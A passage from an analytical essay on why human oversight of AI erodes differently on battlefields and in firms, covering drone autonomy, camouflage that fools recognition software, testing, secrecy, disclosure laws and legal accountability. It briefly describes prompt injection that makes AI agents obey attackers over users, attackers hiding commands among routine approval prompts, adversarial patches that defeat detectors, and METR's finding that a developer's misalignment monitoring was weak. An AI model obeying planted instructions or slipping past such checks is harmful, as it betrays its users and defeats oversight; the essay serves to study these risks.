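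So jamming favours any drone that doesn't need radio, whether or not a person is flying it. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) names fibre-optic cable and computer vision as the technologies now defeating electronic warfare. The choice between them depends partly on distance. A cable adds weight, can snag and eventually runs out. Axe describes drones that strike supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, which is much too far for a cable, so AI guidance has the advantage there.

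Terminal guidance removes less human oversight than the word "autonomous" suggests, because a person still approves the target. But that person may lose the power to call off the attack in its last seconds. The LITAVR's pilot can still call it off as long as the signal lasts, and can blow the drone up in flight. The farther away the software can lock on, the longer the period in which a person may be unable to intervene. According to CSIS, that distance has risen from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 72 seconds to cover two kilometres, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target.

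Before terminal guidance, a drone that lost its signal usually failed to hit anything. A drone with terminal guidance may now complete the attack after losing its signal, when nobody can call it off.

### Decoys and disguises

Software that chooses targets is easier to fool than software that only follows one. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that Russian forces began painting trucks with zebra stripes in 2026. Recognition software learns from thousands of labelled pictures which colours, patterns and textures go with which objects. If none of the pictures shows a striped truck, the software may not recognise one. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a person easily sees through the disguise, while the software needs retraining on thousands of new images. The Russians can then change the pattern, and may already have started,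 since later photographs show a truck painted in swirls.

Engineers call this weakness brittleness. Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's group, explains that such software often relies on a few specific features, which paint can hide. In 2023, Russia laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a plane disguised this way.

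Making the software less brittle can make it more dangerous to civilians. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, points out that a system trained on military buses shouldn't apply what it has learned to school buses. Software that accepts only close matches will miss painted army trucks, but if it accepts looser matches, it may attack other vehicles that resemble them. The Ukrainian drones look for targets on roads that soldiers and civilians share, so a person who can tell a striped army truck from a delivery van is useful for both military and moral reasons.

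Human pilots also notice things that software misses. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see, even though the AI had been trained on footage of Russian tanks in fields. He expected this to improve. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems makes such software, said that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty and that the next version will match the best pilots. But that certainty is the model's own estimate, and it can be high even when the target is a decoy.

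People can be deceived too. CSIS argues that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, if it gets continual updates. Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026) describes how a Russian drone that was sending back video blew up a fake F-16 at a Ukrainian air base in January 2026. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects automatic recognition to increase the demand for "good enough" decoys. An army facing machines might get by with cheaper fakes than it would need to fool an attentive analyst.

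*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested whether printed patches for the hulls of hostile unmanned boats could fool several camera-based detectors. When a patch's designers had full access to a detector, the patch hid 18% of the boats from a small model and 23% from a large one. Without access, patches hid at most 16.7% of the boats. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. In 420 attempts, no patch made a hostile boat look like a harmless one. The percentages are rough because there were only 33 to 37 images per detector.

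A sailor overseeing the software who reviews only the boats it flags will never see the ones it misses. To catch those, the sailor also has to watch the camera feed, which takes more time and attention than approving alerts.

To illustrate the combined effect of jamming and deception, we can assume that any working guidance hits 75% of the time, that jamming breaks four in five radio links, and that people always recognise the target.

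| Who selects and steers | What the enemy does | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects and steers by radio | Jams the link | 15% |
| Pilot selects and steers by cable | Jams the radio frequencies | 75% |
| Pilot selects, software steers at the end | Jams the link after the lock | 75% |
| Software selects and steers | Jams the link | 75% |
| Software selects and steers | Jams the link and fools half the drones | 37.5% |

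With these numbers, disguises would have to fool the software more than 80% of the time before a pilot with a jammed radio link did better. Deception alone is therefore little reason to keep a human in control if radio is the only link to the drone. But once a cable or terminal guidance solves the jamming problem, even a modest rate of deception makes it worth having a person choose the target. The Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses, reportedly works this way. Software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then attacks it on its own.

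The table counts only hits on real targets, so a drone that flies into an empty field and one that flies into a school bus are equal failures, because both waste a drone. The enemy's disguises therefore reward accurate targeting but don't penalize harm to bystanders.

### Attackers in the market

Firms face hackers and fraudsters rather than jammers, and most of these attackers want the system to keep running but do something it shouldn't, such as pay a false invoice. A common attack on AI agents is to hide instructions in a web page or document so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. An obvious defence is to require a person's approval before the agent sends money or deletes files, so the threat of attack gives firms a reason to add oversight.

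Fraudsters do target people. In 2024 the engineering company Arup confirmed that an employee in Hong Kong had transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. But a firm can respond by requiring a second signature or a call back to a known number. It can also hold a suspicious payment until the next day, whereas a drone that has lost its signal can't wait in the air until its pilot regains contact. Even when hackers lock a company's staff out of their computers, letting those computers act unsupervised is rarely safer.

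The contrast has exceptions. Banks let software block suspicious card payments within a fraction of a second, because nobody could review them all in time, and customers dispute mistakes afterwards. Approval prompts can also be a security weakness. Most testers in the Claude Code experiment let a dangerous command through. An attacker who hides a command among many routine requests has a good chance of getting a tired user to approve it, so firms that know this have a security reason to rely less on approval.

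Still, a firm that decides to keep a person in charge seldom has an opponent who can physically prevent it. An army's opponent can jam its communications, so the army must pay for cables, better radios or protected operators to keep the same control. Jamming is therefore one of the strongest reasons to expect more pressure on human oversight on the battlefield than in the market, at least for weapons that operate beyond a secure connection.

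### Testing before use

Testers can look for these weaknesses before an enemy or a criminal does, if they have the time. The programme for the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, cut its testing short. A rotor that descends too fast can sink into its own downwash and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state. According to a Government Accountability Office investigation cited in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the programme planned 103 tests of this condition but ran only 33, because of "schedule pressures". In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager later acknowledged that a funding deadline had taken priority over complete testing.

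Nobody can be sure that the other 70 tests would have prevented the crash. The pressure to skip them came from a peacetime budget schedule, with no enemy about to field a better aircraft. A software company faces the same kind of deadline before a product launch. The programme skipped the tests even though its own side's crews would die in a crash, so the risk to one's own troops doesn't always ensure care.

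AI is harder to test than a rotor. An engineer can plot the speeds at which an aircraft loses lift, but nobody can list every image a camera might capture. A drone could pass every test with green trucks and fail on the first one with zebra stripes. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, doubted whether the usual methods of verifying software would work for deep learning at all.

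In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Most industries have no equivalent. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people to about 45, as O'Donnell (2025) reported in *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems*. His memo called some of the office's functions redundant. The armed services still test their own equipment, but the cut weakened the office that can tell Congress when a service has tested too little, as happened with the Osprey.

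Spending on autonomy, by contrast, is rising. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body that buys and integrates unmanned systems, started in late 2025 with $225 million and that the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, 240 times as much. If Congress grants even a small part of the increase, the remaining testers will have many more systems to examine and less time for each.

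CSIS recommends testing autonomous systems in American training and exercises now, so that the armed forces learn how the systems fail before a war. Exercises can include jamming and decoys, and a unit can stop an exercise when something goes wrong. But exercises can't fully replace an enemy, because the opposing team uses only tricks its own side has thought of.

Testing requirements for civilian products vary. A medical device may need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, while a company can usually have an AI agent work on its accounts without outside approval. But users can also test any product on open sale. Anyone with a subscription to a coding agent can try to break it and publish the result, and the study of coding agents and files drew on such reports. Researchers can't test an army's targeting software this way because it isn't sold to the public.

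### What outsiders can learn

Armed forces have a good reason to hide some test results. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian accelerator, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting to Russia's new camouflage but wouldn't discuss how. If he had named the patterns that still defeat the software, Russia could have used them on its vehicles. CSIS reports that Ukraine also encrypts the AI on its drones so that Russian engineers can't copy it from the wreckage. Software companies keep security flaws secret too, but usually only until they have a fix.

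Secrecy that keeps information from an enemy also keeps it from the public. Sullivan notes that the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy has classified annexes on its "special initiatives". The strategy also calls for a "wartime approach to blockers", meaning the procedures that slow adoption. Sullivan argues that courts defer heavily to the executive branch on national security, even though officials have their own reasons to present new technology as effective and lawful. The government can also withhold evidence in lawsuits.

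Specialists disagree about whether anyone has used fully autonomous weapons. Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon can yet navigate, choose a target and strike it without a person. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same analysis, however, it writes that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports a Ukrainian drone engineer's account of ten drones that attacked near Bakhmut in 2024 with no connection to an operator, hitting a couple of soldiers and a truck. The article calls his account the only evidence of deaths from such attacks. Ukraine's defence ministry now requires a person to verify targets, but outsiders have few ways to check whether every unit complies.

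Military secrecy is incomplete. The public knows about the Osprey's missing tests because a federal auditor investigated and published its findings. Congressional committees can see classified programmes, and soldiers and journalists post videos from the front. But auditors often investigate after the damage is done, and videos tend to show hits rather than misses.

American states have started to require more openness from companies that develop the most capable AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers must report incidents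 within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, though only from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight". The harm must involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not count a lawful military strike among the risks it assesses, even if its model chose the target. SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents to protect national security or their own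 trade secrets.

States can't close this gap by regulating the Pentagon, because the Constitution doesn't let them govern federal operations. The laws also barely cover firms that use AI. SB 53 doesn't require a bank to disclose that it dismissed the people who check its lending software, since the bank didn't develop the model. The new disclosure rules therefore cover only a few developers and their worst risks. Most decisions about human oversight, commercial as well as military, remain undisclosed.

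Developers also keep secrets, especially about models that they use internally and haven't released. These models may write the company's code and run its experiments, but customers can't test them. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't use it to obtain them.

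Some developers let outsiders see more than the law requires. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

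METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned this only because Anthropic let METR see the private material and publish its assessment. A classified targeting system normally gets less outside scrutiny than this. But the review covered one company, which had agreed to it, and a less confident developer could have refused.

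### Judging a hidden record

Suppose a firm and an army each use an AI system 10,000 times, and each system fails seriously 20 times. If outsiders hear of half the firm's failures but only one in 20 of the army's, they will count ten for the firm and one for the army. The army's system will look ten times as safe, although the two are equally reliable.

A spotless record needs the same correction. If f is the true failure rate, n the number of uses and q the share of failures that become known, outsiders should expect to hear of about n·q·f failures. When that number is 3, there is only about a 5% chance of hearing of none. So if nobody has heard of a failure, f is probably below

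3/(q·n)

With 10,000 uses, that limit is 0.06% for the firm, where q is one half, and 0.6% for the army, where q is one in 20. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when an enemy finds a trick and repeats it. Outsiders also have to guess q, because they can't count unreported failures.

A lack of reported failures therefore doesn't show that military AI is safe, nor does a long list of chatbot scandals show that commercial AI is worse. Secrecy doesn't prove recklessness either, since a classified test may have been excellent. Safer evidence comes from facts that don't depend on anyone admitting a failure, such as how many planned tests a programme ran, how many people work in the testing office, and whether an army buys drones controlled through a cable or drones that finish the attack alone.

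Secrecy weakens an organisation's incentive to prevent errors by making them less likely to be discovered. If each discovered error costs the organisation $1 million, a 50% chance of discovery makes the expected cost $500,000 per error, and a 5% chance makes it $50,000. In the earlier example, a $2 reviewer was worth keeping only if each error cost more than $40,000, so with a 5% chance of discovery the reviewer would only just be worth keeping. Secrecy weakens the incentive to avoid friendly fire much less, because a unit usually finds out when a drone hits its own soldiers.

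## Who answers in person: commanders and company officers

An officer or executive who could personally face prison or a ruined career has a reason to keep supervising an AI system even when the organisation would save money by stopping. Damages, by contrast, come out of the organisation's budget. Armed forces have a long-established rule that holds individuals responsible, called command responsibility, and company law has several looser ones. Whether these rules protect human oversight depends partly on whether anyone can be held responsible under them when a machine makes the mistake.

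### Command responsibility

Under command responsibility, a court can punish a superior for subordinates' crimes. The two main treaty versions are Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) and Article 28 of the Rome Statute (1998), which founded the International Criminal Court. A prosecutor has to prove three things besides the subordinate's crime.

- The accused was a superior with control over the people who committed the crime. Rank alone isn't enough, and under the Rome Statute someone without a formal post can qualify by acting as a commander.
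- The superior had the required knowledge. Under the Protocol, superiors must have known of the crime or had information that should have led them to that conclusion. The Rome Statute is stricter with military commanders, because it also covers those who should have known in the circumstances.
- The superior failed to take the measures within his or her power to prevent the crime or have it punished.

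The US has joined neither treaty, but its Supreme Court accepted the principle in 1946, when it let stand the death sentence of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Convictions are hard to get. The International Criminal Court first convicted a commander under Article 28 in 2016. He was Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. Appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial court had misjudged what a commander could do about troops in another country.

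Command responsibility fits AI badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes an ambulance for an armoured truck and destroys it. If a soldier had deliberately destroyed the ambulance, the soldier would be guilty of a war crime, and the commander might be liable for not preventing it. But software has no intentions and can't be tried, and the operator who launched the drone expected it to attack armour. Nobody has committed a crime, so the commander isn't liable as a superior.

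Prosecutors can also charge the commander directly, for example for sending a weapon into a crowded town while knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians. However, the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who carelessly overestimated the weapon would probably escape conviction. National military law can punish carelessness. American courts-martial, for example, can punish dereliction of duty, which includes neglect, even if nobody committed a war crime. This charge fits AI cases better, but the penalties are much lighter, and the commander's own side decides whether to prosecute.

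### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call the lack of anyone to hold responsible a "responsibility gap", a term that Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, credits to Andreas Matthias, who wrote about learning machines in 2004. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 essay *Killer Robots*. He argued that a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and considered three candidates. The programmer may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and can't foresee everything a learning system will do. The commander gave the order but didn't choose the target. The machine chose the target, but punishing it is meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them fully but can't take the blame themselves.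 He concluded that using the weapons would be unethical.

The main reply is that the commander who chose to use the system remains accountable. Commanders have never controlled everything that follows from an order. An artillery officer can't steer a shell in flight, but still answers for firing it at a town. Sparrow would object that a shell doesn't pick its own target, but a commander can know how often a weapon goes wrong without knowing when it will. If tests show that one drone in 50 attacks the wrong object, a commander who sends out 100 should expect about two such attacks, with an 87% chance of at least one. It isn't unfair to blame the commander for accepting that risk.

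The reply works less well if nobody has measured the risk, and responsibility then moves towards whoever bought or approved the system without adequate tests. Drinkall's experiment suggests how much the choice of system can matter. He had language models play governments in 90 simulated crises and counted their attacks on civilian objects. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, almost four times as many as Google's Gemini-2.5, which averaged 0.90. Both models are now old, and neither had been adapted for military use. But an official who had results like these and still picked the more dangerous model could hardly blame the model for the resulting harm.

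Responsibility is harder to assign when many people each contribute a little to a decision. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an unusually clear example of one person taking the blame. He was leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when his snipers, his machine-gunners and intercepted radio messages all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

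With AI, there may be no single person responsible for the equivalent decision. In Tan's scenario of the scattered tank formation, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful attack on whatever the swarm found later. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher of military ethics quoted by Small Wars Journal, argues that as a system becomes more autonomous, its developers' decisions increasingly determine what happens. Command responsibility doesn't normally apply to those developers, who work for a company and command no troops.

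### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy tries to prevent a gap by assigning duties to the people who design, approve and use a weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. It does not ban them, but they must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further input from the operator.

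The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that human judgment in this sense means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. An officer who releases a swarm over a chosen area for an hour might therefore meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that operators can understand the controls, that tests included likely enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram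 the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

Many systems never need this review. Terminal guidance of the kind Ukrainian drones use is exempt as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment are also exempt. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or to software that isn't part of a weapon system, so a program that only proposes targets may fall outside it. The House Armed Services Committee wants to cover such programs by extending the directive to mission planning. A defence analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said this would be a "big change".

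The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review and its checklist, so the rule on human judgment and the duty of care still apply. But senior officials no longer check whether the weapon meets the rule on human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. It is also easiest to justify in a war, when commanders have the strongest reasons to want weapons that act alone.

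Outsiders have little evidence of how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* offers a more favourable explanation, that the process was so rigorous no one had tried to get the signatures. If that is right, a personal duty to sign can deter people from proposing a weapon. But an unused review is equally consistent with a policy that exempted every weapon the armed forces wanted at the time.

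Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

The rules may soon change. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. According to CSIS, the Pentagon must then review it every year to keep pace with AI. Regular review could close gaps, but it also gives the department a yearly chance to loosen the rules, and Trump also told it in the same memorandum to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

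### The Senate's framework

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put many of these rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes its main provisions. People would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

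The draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to target one. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would also essentially ban the use of AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from the directive and is still flexible, but no one could remove it without Congress's agreement.

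The new records could make command responsibility easier to apply. If a commander keeps using a system after five reported near misses, a prosecutor could use the records to show that the commander had received information about the danger. The records could also protect a commander whose system had never shown the fault before.

The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the draft also orders the department to prepare for AI agents "at scale and speed". The draft relies on the office of operational testing to check the weapons, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia consulted for *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), considers the provision a step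 forward. But he warns that without ways to hold people accountable, it may preserve only the appearance of human control.

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to nine. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The House committee released the final text of the defence bill on 8 December (Smith 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Both chambers still had to vote on it, so the Senate's framework was not yet law.

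### International talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed a nonbinding principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because machines can't be accountable. About 30 countries want to ban autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the US does not support a ban.

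The UN hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. Tan attributes the lack of progress partly to disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. The expert group drafting possible rules was due to report to the Convention's review conference in November 2026. The Convention decides by consensus, so a single government can block a rule that nearly all the others want. A state that expects an advantage from unsupervised weapons can therefore easily avoid a legal duty to supervise them.

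### How often officers answer for mistakes

Commanders' conduct depends less on the text of these rules than on what happens to officers after a wrongful strike. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a building held by the Taliban, but the targeting system pointed to an empty field, so they searched for a building that fitted the description and chose the hospital. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people, including a general, with penalties such as suspension, removal from command and letters of reprimand. It brought no criminal charges, because investigators found that nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

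The Pentagon punished nobody for a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had mistaken an aid worker's car for a bomber's. An Air Force inspector found mistakes but no violation of the law.

Officers can also escape severe punishment when the victims are allies. In 2002 an American pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar and killed four. Prosecutors first charged him with manslaughter, but a general later found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672.

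These cases are too few to show how often officers face punishment, and none involved AI that chose its own target. But they suggest that an officer who makes an honest mistake risks a reprimand rather than prison. A reprimand can end an officer's chances of promotion, yet that risk may not outweigh the consequences of hesitating. A commander who holds back and loses soldiers to an ambush also has to answer for that, usually much sooner.

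Since 2025 the Pentagon has weakened some of the offices that help commanders avoid such mistakes. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether a strike is lawful, and a lawyer who fears dismissal may object less often. The Pentagon has also cut civilian-harm staff, including at Central Command, so commanders hear less often about their own errors. That makes further errors more likely and makes it harder to prove that commanders knew of a problem.

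### Officers' trust in AI

An officer who expects to answer for a strike might distrust a machine's advice. In 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who studies drone warfare, surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that they did not trust AI weapons automatically. Their trust depended on the weapon's purpose and on how much human control and outside regulation came with it. This supports the view that military culture resists giving up oversight. But officers answering a survey have time to think, and fewer may insist on control when they are tired and under fire.

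Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, can undermine oversight even among people who value it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in which they could take advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently. If the pattern holds for soldiers, the Pentagon's rapid distribution of AI tools could move many of them from mild suspicion to overconfidence before they learn where the tools fail.

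Fear of hitting their own side doesn't always keep crews alert either. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that crews had been trained to trust the system's largely automatic software. The crews had good personal and professional reasons to avoid killing allied pilots, but they lacked the time and habits to question the system.

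Training could give officers the combat skills they need to know when to overrule the software. The Senate committee's draft includes a proposal by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton to study how AI affects these essential skills.

### Directors and executives

Company officers don't have a general equivalent of command responsibility. The closest is the duty of oversight in Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that tells them about serious legal and safety problems. They breach the duty only if they make no such effort or knowingly ignore the warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused three deaths from listeria, because the board had no system of its own for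 monitoring food safety. A lower court extended the duty to officers in 2023.

This duty fits AI in one respect, because a shareholder doesn't have to show that any employee committed a crime. A board that never asks how its company's AI makes medical decisions could be in a position like that of Blue Bell's board. But the duty protects the company rather than the people its products injure, and insurers usually pay when directors settle. Courts are also reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks. If no law requires human review, a board that considers the dangers and then drops the reviewers has probably met its duty.

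The responsible corporate officer doctrine is much stricter. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had delegated the cleaning to others and said he could have done nothing more. The Court held that executives are guilty of an offence under food and drug law if they had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove they intended the violation or even knew of it. An executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence.

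Park was fined only $250, but executives in later cases have gone to jail. Austin and Peter DeCoster, two owners of an egg company, each received three months after a salmonella outbreak in 2010 made thousands of people ill.

The doctrine would fit an AI system better than command responsibility does, because liability depends on whether an executive could have prevented the violation, regardless of whether an employee or a program caused it. It could apply to the maker of an AI medical device, since food and drug law also covers devices. But it applies in only a few fields, mainly food, drugs and some environmental offences. A bank executive whose lending software wrongly refuses thousands of loans would not normally face such a charge.

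| Rule | Who answers | Fault required | Must a subordinate commit a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility (Rome Statute) | Military commanders | Knew or should have known, and didn't act | Yes |
| Dereliction of duty (US military law) | Members of the armed forces | Neglect is enough | No |
| Directors' duty of oversight (Delaware) | Directors and executives | Bad faith | No |
| Responsible corporate officer (US food and drug law) | Executives with authority over the problem | Failure to prevent or correct a violation | No, but somebody must have broken the law |

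### Europe's duty of human oversight

The European Union has gone further than the US by writing human oversight into civilian law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or serve as safety components in machines. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some remote facial recognition systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

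The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it so that it would start by 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and by 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission argued that companies needed technical standards first. The delay would allow firms to reduce oversight for another year or more without breaching Article 14.

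The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU countries keep control of their own security. Its rule on human oversight, the most detailed in Europe, will therefore apply to a company that uses AI to screen job applicants but not to an army that uses it to screen targets. National law and the law of war still bind the army, but neither contains a comparable list of what a human overseer must be able to do.

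The Act also doesn't make an executive personally liable. A company that breaches Article 14 or 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine gives the company a reason to appoint an overseer, but it may appoint someone too junior to stop a profitable product.

### Moral crumple zones

A junior overseer can also take the blame for decisions made much higher up. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

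In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had found that Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was in control, and did little to make sure its drivers were watching the road. Vasquez was careless, but her managers had designed a job in which a lapse of attention was likely and could be fatal.

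Armed forces can do the same. In 1994 two American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised controllers aboard a radar plane nearby, and the court acquitted him. With an AI targeting system, the analyst who confirmed the last target would be just as easy to single out. An inquiry would find the analyst's name and the time of approval in the log, but the review might have been short because of a dozen staffing and procurement decisions.

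The risk of blame can make an operator more careful, but that helps little if the operator doesn't have enough time. If the operator faces the penalty while a superior sets the pace, the superior loses nothing by speeding it up. Command responsibility should correct this by holding superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes, but a tired analyst's honest mistake when working with AI isn't a crime, so the superior who caused the fatigue isn't liable either.

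### Real oversight or a signature

A personal duty changes behaviour only if the person who bears it can still refuse. Suppose a headquarters has one officer to approve 60 AI-proposed targets an hour, and a proper check takes five minutes. The threat of punishment might lead the officer to check 12 targets and reject or postpone the other 48, which would preserve real oversight. Or the officer might sign all 60 because the commander expects it. The headquarters would need five officers to check every target properly.

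Existing rules do little to prevent the second outcome. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment, and the EU's AI Act requires competent overseers with authority. Neither sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of decisions per person. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that this mismatch in speed worried critics at a September hearing in Washington. A further difficulty, according to Lushenko, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer also consulted, is that officials can argue that designers have already built the necessary human checks into the weapon.

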